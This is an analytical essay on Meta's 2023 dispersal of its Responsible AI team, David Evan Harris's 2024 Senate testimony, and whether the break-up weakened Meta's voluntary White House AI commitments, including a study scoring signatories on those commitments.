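# Meta's 2023 break-up of its Responsible AI team as evidence about voluntary safety commitments

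## What was Meta's Responsible AI team, and how was it broken up?

Responsible AI was a team at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The team studied the harms that Meta's AI systems could cause, chiefly treating some groups of users worse than others, and built tools to help engineers find such problems. In November 2023, Meta broke up the team and moved most of its staff into the group that develops generative AI, the kind of system that produces text and images. Four months earlier, Meta and six other companies had made promises about AI safety at the White House. David Evan Harris, a former member, later told a US Senate subcommittee that the team no longer existed and argued that voluntary self-regulation does not work.

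Anyone who uses the case this way is claiming that Meta dissolved a team, that its commitment to safety eroded, and that a law would have prevented this. Each claim needs different evidence. The first is about what happened inside Meta between 2018 and 2023. Press reports and Meta's own posts cover those events reasonably well, but leave gaps at some of the most important points.

### Origins

The team grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had harvested the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with the team's leader, company executives, and current and former employees. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to look into how the company's algorithms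 affected society. Quiñonero had created some of Facebook's first algorithms for targeting content at users, and had led the group that spread machine learning through its products. In April 2018 he set up the Society and AI Lab (SAIL) with five people. In 2020 the lab merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

This history explains most of the disagreement over when the team began and how big it was. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, gives 2020 and a starting staff of 30. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Quiñonero took charge of a Responsible AI division in 2018. The 2020 date refers to the merger and the 2018 date to the lab, and the figures of five and 30 refer to different groups. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team To Focus More On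 Generative AI* gives 2019, which matches neither event. The only event in Hao's account near that date is the arrival of Rachad Alao, the team's engineering director, in April 2019.

At first the lab's members considered a broad range of ideas, including software that would spot comments expressing extreme views and hide them by default, with an option to reveal them. Former employees told Hao that money and support were hard to get for work that didn't help Facebook grow. In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans accused the big platforms of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, met with Quiñonero for the first time since the lab's creation, and bias in AI systems became the lab's top priority. The lab then received more staff and money. Facebook denied acting to protect growth or get ahead of regulation, and a spokesperson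 told Hao that it built the team "because it was the right thing to do."

Whatever the motive, the choice left the team with a narrower job than its name suggests. Hao found that the team never had a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation, and that no other team had one.

### What the team did, and what it could require

The team's best-known product was Fairness Flow, a tool that measures whether a model performs better or worse for different groups of people. A model can do well on average and still fail one group badly, so engineers need separate figures for each group. With Fairness Flow, they could compare, for example, a face-detection model's accuracy across ages, genders and skin tones, and check the human-labelled data used in training. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, two of the team's managers, Kloumann and Tannen (2021), acknowledged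 that the tool could not analyse every type of model. It could also only diagnose problems, so when it revealed a gap in performance, people had to decide what to do about it.

Deciding was hard because definitions of fairness can conflict, and the tool's guidelines listed four. A speech recognition engineer might ask for equal accuracy on every accent, or only for a minimum accuracy on each. A model could meet that minimum on every accent and still be more accurate on some than on others.

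Facebook (2021) described the rest of the team's work in a post on its "five pillars" of responsible AI. The team advised product groups through fairness consultations, helped develop model cards (short, standardised documents that describe a model), and had begun to write an impact assessment for AI products. It had also drawn up a framework for rating each product's progress on fairness. Product teams within the AI organisation were starting to write this into their goals, and Facebook aimed "to eventually require" similar goals across the company. In the same post, Facebook mentioned an AI Red Team that tested its content-policing systems against attack, but did not place it inside Responsible AI.

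Most of this work was advisory. Kloumann and Tannen described Fairness Flow as "available" to product teams. Hao reported that testing for fairness was "largely optional", that none of the teams working directly on the news feed or advertising had to do it, and that their pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. The early members of SAIL had hoped it would become a central hub able to stop projects that broke its guidelines, but by 2021 nobody enforced those guidelines.

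Facebook's Responsible AI team could not stop a launch, but members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, a company vice president, could. In a case study for Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team explained that a fair misinformation detector need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If one side posted more misinformation, the detector should flag more of that side's posts. Members of Kaplan's team followed the opposite rule, that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals, and held back models that did. A former researcher told Hao that one of the models they stopped was a detector of false medical claims, which had clearly shrunk the audience for anti-vaccine campaigns. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team said that similar cases in the press were isolated and mischaracterised. Many of these incidents happened before the company adopted Fairness Flow, so they are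 poor evidence that anyone overruled the Responsible AI team, but better evidence of which staff had a veto.

Unlike Fairness Flow, one part of the work had legal force. In its review of 2022, Meta (2023) described a new system for housing advertisements, which it had designed as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system compares the age, gender and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who see an ad with those of the audience the advertiser selected. If the two groups differ widely, it adjusts delivery to bring them closer, using aggregate figures rather than individuals' details. Such a settlement is a binding rule, like a statute, regulation or court order, because an authority can enforce it against the company. Meta presented the system as part of its Responsible AI efforts, although it credited those efforts to people from several teams.

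### Reorganisation and cuts, 2022 to 2023

Meta's Responsible AI team had been in decline for some time before the company broke it up in November 2023. On 2 June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it would split up its central AI organisation and move the AI teams into product groups. The chief technology officer said the central structure had helped in some areas but made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. The recommendations and advertising teams went to product engineering. Responsible AI went to Social Impact, which, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, built tools to help nonprofits use the company's platform. This did not bring the team closer to the feeds and ads whose models it mainly examined.

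The team was also losing its sponsors. Quiñonero had left in 2021, Andrew Bosworth had replaced Schroepfer as chief technology officer, and Jerome Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI, left in June 2022. Accounts differ on who wanted the reorganisation. Meta's announcement credited the plan to Pesenti, but according to Benzinga's summary, Bosworth arranged Responsible AI's new place in the company.

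In September 2022 Meta closed Responsible Innovation, a different team that people often confuse with Responsible AI. It dated from 2018 and had about two dozen staff, including engineers and ethics specialists. In *Breadth & depth*, its founder, Stewart (2021), compared it to a general practitioner: it met product teams early in the design process, considered a wide range of possible harms, and referred the teams to specialists where needed, including staff who worked on responsible uses of AI. In *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, Taylor (2022) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report of the closure and described it alongside Meta's falling revenue and share price. Meta said that it remained committed to the team's aims and that most members would move to other roles, though it did not guarantee all of them a job.

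Zuckerberg then declared 2023 a "year of efficiency", which brought layoffs and team mergers across the company. According to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, Meta laid off some members of the Responsible AI team earlier in the year.

On 21 July 2023, in the middle of these cuts, the White House announced that Meta had agreed to eight commitments, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them as testing of models by internal and outside experts, information sharing, security for unreleased models, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The seventh, on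 research, also mentions trust and safety teams, the staff who find and limit abuse on a company's products. All eight are voluntary, meaning they are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm note, describes them as "non-binding", and O'Brien and Miller's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) observed that they did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

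In October 2023 Business Insider published the most detailed account of the team's condition. According to Benzinga's summary, the team had grown from 30 people to nearly 40, then shrunk to an estimated 25. Benzinga notes that AI tools helped to produce the summary, so its finer details may be unreliable. The team's purpose had also shifted towards legal compliance. One insider said the question had become how "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again." Pesenti told Business Insider that the shift, which he found "reasonable", had begun in 2022 under Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical engineering lead. He acknowledged that not everyone had welcomed it.

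IBTimes UK, citing the same report, added that layoffs had left "a shell of a team" and that its members had little control over their work and had to negotiate at length before starting an initiative. "Shell" seems strong for a team that went from 30 people to 25, and it fits the complaint about autonomy better. The team had still released more than 20 system cards, which publicly explain how the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram work, although some insiders thought this had taken too long.

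### The break-up

On 18 November 2023 the technology news site The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was splitting up the team. Most members would move to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February, and others to the AI infrastructure group, which was responsible for the underlying computing systems. Meta was prioritising generative AI at the time. In October it had started to roll out generative tools for advertisers, and two days before the report it had shown new systems for editing images and generating video.

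Reuters published two versions of the story that day. In the first, Gursimran Kaur wrote that Meta was "breaking up" the team, attributing this to The Information, and noted that Meta had not immediately replied. Reuters updated the story about three hours later, after Meta emailed a statement. The updated version, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (2023), used the softer verb "dispersing" and added Meta's purpose for the move, which was to bring the staff closer to the development of core products. It also reported that they would go on working to prevent harm from AI. Both versions gave the same destinations for the staff.

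The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* quotes Meta spokesman Jon Carvill as saying that the changes would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs", and that the staff in the generative AI group would still support work on responsible AI across Meta. IBTimes UK adds his assurance that Meta would continue to "prioritise and invest in" safe development. Meta did not deny that the team had ceased to exist as a unit, and Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023) attributes the news that Meta had "disbanded" it to a company spokesperson. Newsio also describes the team as "dedicated to regulating the safety" of Meta's AI ventures, which overstates the team's power.

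Meta had given much the same answer when it closed Responsible Innovation, and it did so again in 2026. That October, it ended its arrangement with AI safety specialists from the start-up Virtue AI (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). It had hired them only about three months earlier, according to a Korean report (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). A spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said that Meta's AI lab remained focused on safety. Such assurances may have been true each time, but a company would offer them whether or not the work was going to continue, so they are weak evidence without some detail about who does the work now.

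### Dissolution or embedding?

One reading of the November reorganisation is that Meta dissolved its central, though weak, check on the harms of its AI. Another is that it chose embedding, which means placing safety staff inside product groups instead of in a separate central team.

Several outside observers thought the move made sense from a management standpoint. Michael Bennett, who led responsible AI work at Northeastern University, told TechTarget that the team may have needed to contribute more to revenue, or that Meta may have wanted its members to continue the same work in other parts of the company. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at Forrester, saw the move as part of Meta's "year of efficiency". Kashyap Kompella, who runs the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, found "some logic" in bringing ethics staff closer to engineers, since each side could learn the other's goals and constraints. Alan Pelz-Sharpe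 of Deep Analysis was more critical, saying that the rush to profit would always win without strong policing of AI.

Bennett also suggested that Meta expected new laws within a year or so, and that complying with them would soon matter more than advice from an internal ethics team. But Business Insider had reported a month earlier that the team had already turned to compliance. If so, a company that expected more regulation should have had more use for the team, unless it planned to leave compliance to its lawyers.

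Critics of the break-up tend to understate the case for embedding the team's specialists in product teams. The team had spent more than a year in Social Impact, it had no veto, and product engineers could ignore its tools. A fairness specialist who sits with the people building a chatbot may well get more done than one who has to negotiate for access from outside. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* argues more generally that a central team helps while a technology is new, and that individual business units can manage it themselves once it matures.

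That argument can also count against Meta. Schroepfer had told Hao that the company creates a dedicated team when an area is important, fast-moving and poorly defined, and generative AI, which was new in 2023, fit that description well. He added that product teams take on more of the work as an area matures, "but the central team is still needed" to keep up with the latest research. Kompella reached a similar view from outside the company. He advises clients to involve ethics staff in product development and also to keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, legal matters and compliance. Embedding ethics staff in product teams achieves only the first of these. Staff who report to the head of a product may find it harder to object to its launch, particularly where bonuses depend on growth.

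The facts needed to judge which description fits better have never become public. Neither Meta nor The Information released the full internal post. Meta did not say how many people went to each of the two destinations. If Business Insider's estimate of 25 people still held in November, "most" implies only that at least 13 went to generative AI. Meta did not name the former members' new managers, or the people who would take over Fairness Flow and the unfinished impact assessment. It also did not disclose whether any former members could delay or change a product in their new jobs, which they had mostly been unable to do in their old ones.

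## What did David Evan Harris tell the Senate?

Because Meta disclosed so little about the break-up, the accounts of former employees matter more. David Evan Harris testified to the Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, but he had left Meta before the break-up and mentioned it in only one sentence.

### Harris's years at Meta

Harris gave the fullest account of his career in a mid-2024 interview on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast. He had worked at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, and had taught at UC Berkeley since 2015. He joined Facebook in 2018 because he feared that decisions made there would shape the future of democracy, and he saw little momentum for regulating Facebook from outside.

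Harris's first team built tools for civic life, including one that helped people contact their elected officials. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Facebook moved most of that team to Civic Integrity, which worked against election manipulation. Harris stayed there until some time in 2020 and built a research programme on countries at risk of civil war, genocide or election interference. He then moved to Social Impact, and finally to Responsible AI, where he managed researchers working on fairness and inclusion and on governance and accountability. That team spent much of its time on housing discrimination in Facebook's advertising, the subject of Meta's settlement with the Department of Justice.

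Harris told the podcast that he had been out of the company for about a year and a half, which puts his departure around early 2023. He had left by 29 June 2023, when he called himself a "former researcher" on both teams in *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* (2023), so he was gone before Meta signed the White House commitments in July and broke up the team in November. He knew from experience how Responsible AI worked in its later years, but he was not there to see why Meta ended it.

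### The hearing and the sentence about the team

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists three other witnesses. Helen Toner had sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit until 2023, William Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff, and Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican.

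This was the last of six hearings on AI oversight that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that people from the technology industry dominated the series, and that senators often repeated their claims about AI's benefits without the original caveats. The final panel was more critical. Hawley said the executives who testified earlier always seemed to have a financial interest in their predictions, and that these witnesses did not have "quite the vested interest".

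In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), Harris summarises his work on Civic Integrity and Responsible AI and adds, "Today, those teams do not exist." When he spoke, he called them "those two safety teams", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). He did not say in either version when or why the teams were disbanded, or that most of the Responsible AI staff had moved to the generative AI group. A senator with no other information might well have assumed that Meta had dismissed those staff.

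Harris then said that trust and safety teams across the industry had "shrunk dramatically" over two years and that secrecy had increased. Unlike Civic Integrity, which did much the same work as those teams, Responsible AI did different work, so its end is weaker evidence of that decline.

Harris had been more explicit on the podcast, where he said that the two teams "were not mandatory for the company". He explained that US law did not require Meta to assess systematically how its products affected elections. The European Union's Digital Services Act did require large platforms to assess such risks, reduce them and submit to outside audits. He came no closer than this to arguing that a law would have saved the teams, and a law requiring risk assessments would not necessarily require a company to keep a particular team.

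Harris's written and spoken testimony differ more on the companies' promises. In writing, he called the White House commitments and similar agreements "positive steps", but "not enough". At the hearing, he said there had been "very little clear progress" towards what companies had promised in the White House commitments and the AI elections accord, an agreement among technology companies to combat deceptive uses of AI in the 2024 elections. This is a stronger criticism than "not enough", since a promise can be too modest even if a company keeps it. It is also ambiguous, because "clear" could mean that companies had done little or that outsiders could not see what they had done. Harris gave no figures and did not single out Meta. His written testimony had several attached articles and reports on the industry's record, including an MIT Technology Review article on the first year of the commitments,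 but he did not connect any of them to this claim when he made it.

### Why he thought voluntary measures fail

Harris's main example came from 2018, when Facebook tried to make time on its platforms "time well spent". It showed people fewer viral videos and more content from friends and family. According to Harris, this left a gap that TikTok filled, and by 2024 Facebook and Instagram were trying to win back users with Reels, a format much like the videos they had cut back. He concluded that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one "steps in to fill the void".

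This is an argument about competition. A company that limits a popular but harmful feature may lose users to competitors that still offer it, without preventing much of the harm. Even managers who believe in the limit then have a reason to drop it. A rule that bound every company would remove that disadvantage, so the example supports regulation better than it supports an appeal to companies' consciences.

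Harris also told Blumenthal, in answer to a question, that staff in at least two of the biggest technology companies compare regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners. The bear eats the slowest, so a company only has to avoid being among the slowest. In practice, it needs to point to a competitor doing worse on trust and safety, and any further spending looks like waste.

Competition for users, as in the "time well spent" example, explains why a company might avoid doing much more safety work than its rivals. The bear story explains why it might still do slightly more than the worst of them. If both explanations are right, safety work across an industry will settle a little above the level of its weakest member. When that member makes deep cuts, the others can cut too and still look respectable. Harris did not say this, but it would explain why he went from discussing Meta's teams to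 discussing Twitter, where Elon Musk had reportedly let go of 81% of the staff. That figure covers the whole company, so it does not measure cuts to safety work. On the podcast, Harris recalled that Zuckerberg had later said he admired how lean Musk had made Twitter.

Incentives inside companies also discourage safety work. Early in his time at Facebook, Harris met someone who avoided teams like Civic Integrity because success there meant that nothing happened, so their members could never show impact in a performance review. Mitchell agreed that employees aren't promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist", and added that people who work on safety are therefore less likely to reach positions where they could change the company.

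Harris also attached quotations from ten chief executives, under the heading of calls for regulation, and argued that the firms "don't even trust themselves". The executives' positions varied more than this suggests. Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary. Arvind Krishna of IBM supported regulation "as long as it is light touch". Zuckerberg said Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", which commits him to very little. An executive may also want regulation because it would restrain competitors, which need not mean he distrusts his own company.

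Harris wrote that companies may support regulation in public but "often do not want *that* regulation", meaning whichever bill is under discussion. In California he had seen lobbyists, some of them working through industry groups, ask legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which can turn a binding rule back into a voluntary one. He did not name a bill where this happened, so his account is hard to check.

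### From smaller teams to broken assurances

Almost all of this concerns competition and weak incentives. Harris did not identify a promise that Meta had kept and later neglected. The closest example is "Time well spent", a restraint that Facebook adopted and later moved away from, but he attributed the change to a rival.

Blumenthal asked Harris whether trust and safety teams had shrunk at every company. Harris recommended a report by the advocacy group Free Press on what it called a "Big Tech backslide", and described the layoffs and a retreat from policies meant to protect elections. Blumenthal replied that companies' investment in such teams was the measure of their commitment to safeguards, and that "they have been backsliding, which belies their stated commitment to trust us". Harris responded with the story of the bear.

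Blumenthal's inference is reasonable but incomplete. Staff numbers measure what a company puts into safety, and a smaller team with better tools or more authority could achieve more. A large team, in turn, may have little influence. Mitchell said it helps companies to have responsible AI and trust and safety staff "so that they can tell senators that they have them", but managers usually leave those staff out of critical decisions. If she is right, having a team was only weak evidence of commitment, so breaking it up is also weaker evidence that the commitment changed. Her description fits Responsible AI fairly well, because the team could not stop a launch.

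Saunders described a clearer case of decline. He had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became Superalignment, before resigning in February 2024. The team looked for ways to control AI systems that might outsmart their supervisors. Like Harris, he told the senators that his team no longer existed, but he also explained that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He said that OpenAI often set a release date first and then decided how much safety work to do. His account links the loss of the team to a failure to support its work, which Harris's single sentence about Meta does not do.

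Toner explained how a company can technically keep a commitment while doing less than the public expects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the subcommittee that the company tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before each release. Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate. She said OpenAI's activities could be described that way, but that the real questions were how much was enough and who decided. A safety review could mean that managers included a safety team from the start of a project, or that they handed it a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before launch.

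Toner gave an example of an internal process failing. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board, and Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She also said that people at several companies had asked for outside rules that would help them slow down. Her testimony and Saunders's make it more plausible that internal safeguards weaken under commercial pressure, but both were talking about OpenAI, and neither had inside knowledge of Meta's decision.

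### How well the argument holds up

Harris volunteered to Blumenthal that he had seen one company, TikTok, make progress on safety staffing over the same two years, by hiring many of the people its competitors had let go. This is the most awkward fact for his argument, because TikTok is also the less responsible company in his main example. He gave no numbers, so the claim rests on his word. If he is right, safety staffing did not decline everywhere, and the company that gained from Facebook's restraint was later investing in safeguards. His bear story may help to explain this, since a company that expects regulators to go after it first has the most to gain from improving its safeguards.

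"Time well spent" is also an odd test of safety promises. Harris described it as a change to what people saw in their feeds, intended to improve the time they spent there. He named no public promise that outsiders could have checked, and the change had little to do with the testing, security and labelling that companies promised at the White House. He also gave no evidence that it caused TikTok's rise, which could have happened anyway because people liked the app. If his account is accurate, the example does show how hard it is for one company to keep a policy that drives viewers away. A promise to publish a report on a model requires a much smaller sacrifice and may be easier to keep.

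Harris had a stake in AI legislation. He was a policy adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and had helped write two bills on election deepfakes that were awaiting the governor's signature. He disclosed this and wrote that binding AI regulation had been his priority since he left Meta. His interest in passing laws differed from the financial interest that Hawley saw in earlier witnesses, but it still gave him a reason to choose examples in which voluntary measures fail.

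His views also owed little to the break-up of his old team, though it gave him a vivid example to support them. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (2023), published about two weeks after the news, he recommended registration, licensing and liability, and explained that he had begun researching regulation earlier that year. His main worry there was that companies, including Meta, were releasing models that anyone could download and strip of their safety features.

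### Meta's account the next day

Meta did not testify at Harris's hearing. On 18 September Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, appeared before a different committee, the Senate Intelligence Committee, to discuss foreign interference in elections. In *Testimony of Nick Clegg* (2024) he wrote that around 40,000 people worked on the company's "overall safety and security" and that it had invested more than $20 billion in this since 2016. He cited the White House commitments and the elections accord as part of Meta's work on the risks of AI, but did not mention the Responsible AI team.

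Clegg's figures do not show whether safety work at Meta had shrunk. He gave no earlier staff number, and a running total of spending rises even in a year of cuts. He also did not say how many of the 40,000 worked on AI. The Responsible AI team, at its last estimated size of 25, would have made up less than 0.1 per cent of the 40,000. Because the team was so small, Meta could lose it without visibly changing the total, and its loss is poor evidence about Meta's safety work as a whole.

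He was more specific about AI-generated images. Meta put visible markers on photorealistic images from its own AI feature, along with invisible watermarks and identifying data inside the files. This was close to one of the measures that Harris wanted Congress to require, and Meta had adopted it though no US law required it. The day before, Senator John Kennedy had asked Harris whether any company was giving people proper notice of AI content. Harris said that Google DeepMind's watermarking technology "looks good", though he had not tested it. These examples make Harris's statement that voluntary self-regulation "does not work" too sweeping, and his argument is stronger if limited to measures that would lose a company users or delay a product.

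### What he asked Congress to do

Harris endorsed a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had announced in early September 2023. It proposed transparency rules, legal accountability for harms, and an independent body to license companies developing high-risk AI. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. At the hearing, a year after the announcement, Blumenthal was still promising the text "very, very shortly", so Harris was supporting a set of principles rather than a finished bill.

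Harris singled out three remedies. Liability would let people hold AI companies legally responsible for harm their products cause. Kennedy asked why existing law was not enough, and Toner answered that it was unclear how to divide responsibility among the different companies that build and use an AI system. Licensing would work as it does in medicine or law, where people who violate the profession's code can lose the right to practise. When pressed on what such a code would contain, Harris offered only general principles, such as that AI systems should not injure people or discriminate against them. His December 2023 article was more precise, proposing that regulators be able to block the release of models that failed safety requirements and revoke the licences of repeat offenders.

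The third remedy was provenance data, which shows where content came from. Harris wanted companies to embed it in AI-generated material in a form that is hard to remove. He told Kennedy that a written notice at the edge of a picture is easy to crop out, but a hidden pattern in the pixels is more likely to survive.

None of these measures would have required Meta to keep a Responsible AI team. Liability and licensing could have given it a stronger reason to, because a company that might have to pay for harm, or lose permission to release a model, has more use for people who can find problems early. Meta could still have moved those people to the generative AI group.

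## Did the break-up weaken a promise Meta had made?

Blumenthal took cuts to safety teams as proof that companies were backsliding on their commitments. Applying his argument to Meta requires identifying a promise the company made before November 2023 and finding some record of what it did about that promise afterwards.

A company breaches a commitment when its conduct contradicts the commitment's words. A commitment erodes when the company does less over time to honour it, even if the company never contradicts the words. A single act can establish a breach if the words are clear, but establishing erosion takes at least two comparable measurements, one from before the supposed decline and one from after.

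None of the eight White House commitments requires a company to keep a responsible AI team. The seventh comes closest.

### The wording of the seventh commitment

In the heading of the seventh commitment, companies agree to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. The White House text then adds that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing AI safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing AI's risks.

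It is debatable whether Responsible AI was a trust and safety team. Such teams usually police abuse on a company's products, which Responsible AI did not do. But the White House text uses the phrase more loosely, referring in the second commitment to "advancing the trust and safety of AI". The sentence just before the promise about teams also concerns bias and discrimination, Responsible AI's main subject, so it would be reasonable to include the team. Even so, Meta had many other staff who fitted the usual meaning better, and the promise still applied to them after the break-up.

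Other signatories' replies suggest that they read the seventh commitment mainly as a promise about research. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies how they had kept their AI promises. Google listed research papers, a toolkit for developers and a framework for severe risks under this commitment, and Inflection described work on bias and partnerships with civil society (Brennan Center, 2025). Neither company mentioned a trust and safety team in answering on this commitment. Palantir cited a team, but it was made up of engineers working on privacy and civil liberties.

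The seventh commitment applied to Meta even if its models were not powerful enough to be covered by the others. The July text limits the commitments to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2 but no Meta model. However, the limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models", and the seventh mentions none. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model instead, but it kept that condition, so the threshold still did not apply to the seventh commitment. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so Meta's promise still stood in November.

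The text does not define "empowering", which ordinarily means giving people the authority or resources to act, wherever they work in the company. Embedding could therefore satisfy the promise if the relocated specialists gained a say over launches, but not if they just did ordinary product work. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* describes the move as part of a plan to divert more resources to generative AI, which is compatible with either outcome.

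Meta therefore did not breach the seventh commitment by breaking up the team. The company deserves little credit for this, because the commitment is worded so loosely that hardly any reorganisation could breach it.

### What had changed by July 2023, and what changed after

Meta could have weakened its promise without breaking it, but only changes after it made the promise in July 2023 count as weakening it. Much of Responsible AI's decline came earlier, with the team's move to Social Impact and its turn towards legal compliance in 2022.

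The fall in headcount is harder to date because Benzinga does not say when the team shrank from nearly 40 people to about 25. The layoffs earlier in 2023 suggest that much of the fall came before the commitments, but no published figure shows how many people remained in July, when Meta signed. If the team already had about 25 members by then, only the break-up itself is relevant to the promise.

Meta made one public statement about the team in the months between. In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, dated 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team" to support work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. The Information reported the break-up 29 days later.

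This sentence is more awkward for Meta than anything in the seventh commitment, because it names the team. Strictly, it describes the present and is not a promise about the future, but a government official who read it to learn how Meta managed risk would have expected the team to last more than another month. Business Insider's account of the team that month also casts doubt on the claim of continued investment. It is not known whether the people who approved the statement knew that a reorganisation was coming.

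In the same document, Meta said it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected "things that we have been building into our products for years". If Meta thought the commitments described its existing practice, then its practice in July 2023 is a fair baseline, and that included a central Responsible AI team. By that standard, Meta appears to have weakened its commitments when it dropped the team without saying who would take over its work, unless the work continued elsewhere, as Meta said it would.

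### How Meta scored on the White House commitments

The most thorough study of whether companies kept these promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, August 2025). It scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

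Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this level of agreement substantial and attribute many of the differences to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Companies earned about half the available points, so two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore depend a good deal on judgement.

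The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta and Amazon tied for fifth with 66.7%, or 20 of the 30 indicators. IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 36.7% each. Apple came last with 13.3%. The paper gives two totals for Palantir (36.7% and 47%) and for Scale AI (36.7% and 40%).

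Meta beat the average on every commitment except the security of unreleased models:

| Commitment | Indicators Meta met | Meta's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by internal and outside experts | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 75% | 53% |
| Security of unreleased models | 0 of 3 | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
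| Public reports on models | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

The paper's abstract gives the security average as 17% instead of 23% because of two conflicting scores for Palantir. The high average for identifying AI-generated content is inflated because companies whose main models produce no audio or images received those points automatically.

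Meta missed one indicator under the seventh commitment, on empowering trust and safety teams. To meet it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had enough resources and authority to address risks such as bias and misinformation. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Meta supported the teams behind several safety tools, but found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team.

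Only Google and Inflection earned this point, even though neither had mentioned such teams when the Brennan Center asked about the commitment. The researchers credited them with building safety assessments into the steps before a model's launch and with authorising staff to block malicious users. Building in assessments this way is close to embedding, so Meta might have earned the point without a central team if it had published evidence that its relocated specialists had a formal role in launches.

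### Why the zero does not measure the break-up

Fourteen of the 16 companies scored zero on trust and safety teams, including OpenAI, which had the highest total score. One company's reorganisation cannot explain so many zeros. The researchers used only what companies published about themselves, so press reports of the break-up could not have counted against Meta. A zero means they found no adequate documentation, so a company that scored zero might still have had an empowered team it never described.

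The study also has no earlier score to compare with the one for the end of 2024. Meta might well have scored zero in July 2023 too, since Responsible AI could not stop a launch. But the paper's main text gives a looser version of the test, in which either resources or authority is enough. Under that version, Meta's October 2023 claim that it was investing in the team might have earned the point. The researchers cite Meta's summit statement as evidence for several other indicators, though not for this one. A method that relies on company documents can keep giving credit for arrangements that have ended.

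The scoring rules make a decline even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company can therefore add one programme and cut another without losing a point.

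The study also covers little of the Responsible AI team's own field. No indicator measures whether a company prioritises research on bias, although the heading of the seventh commitment includes a promise to do so. The researchers declined to count Adobe's work on fairness as AI safety research.

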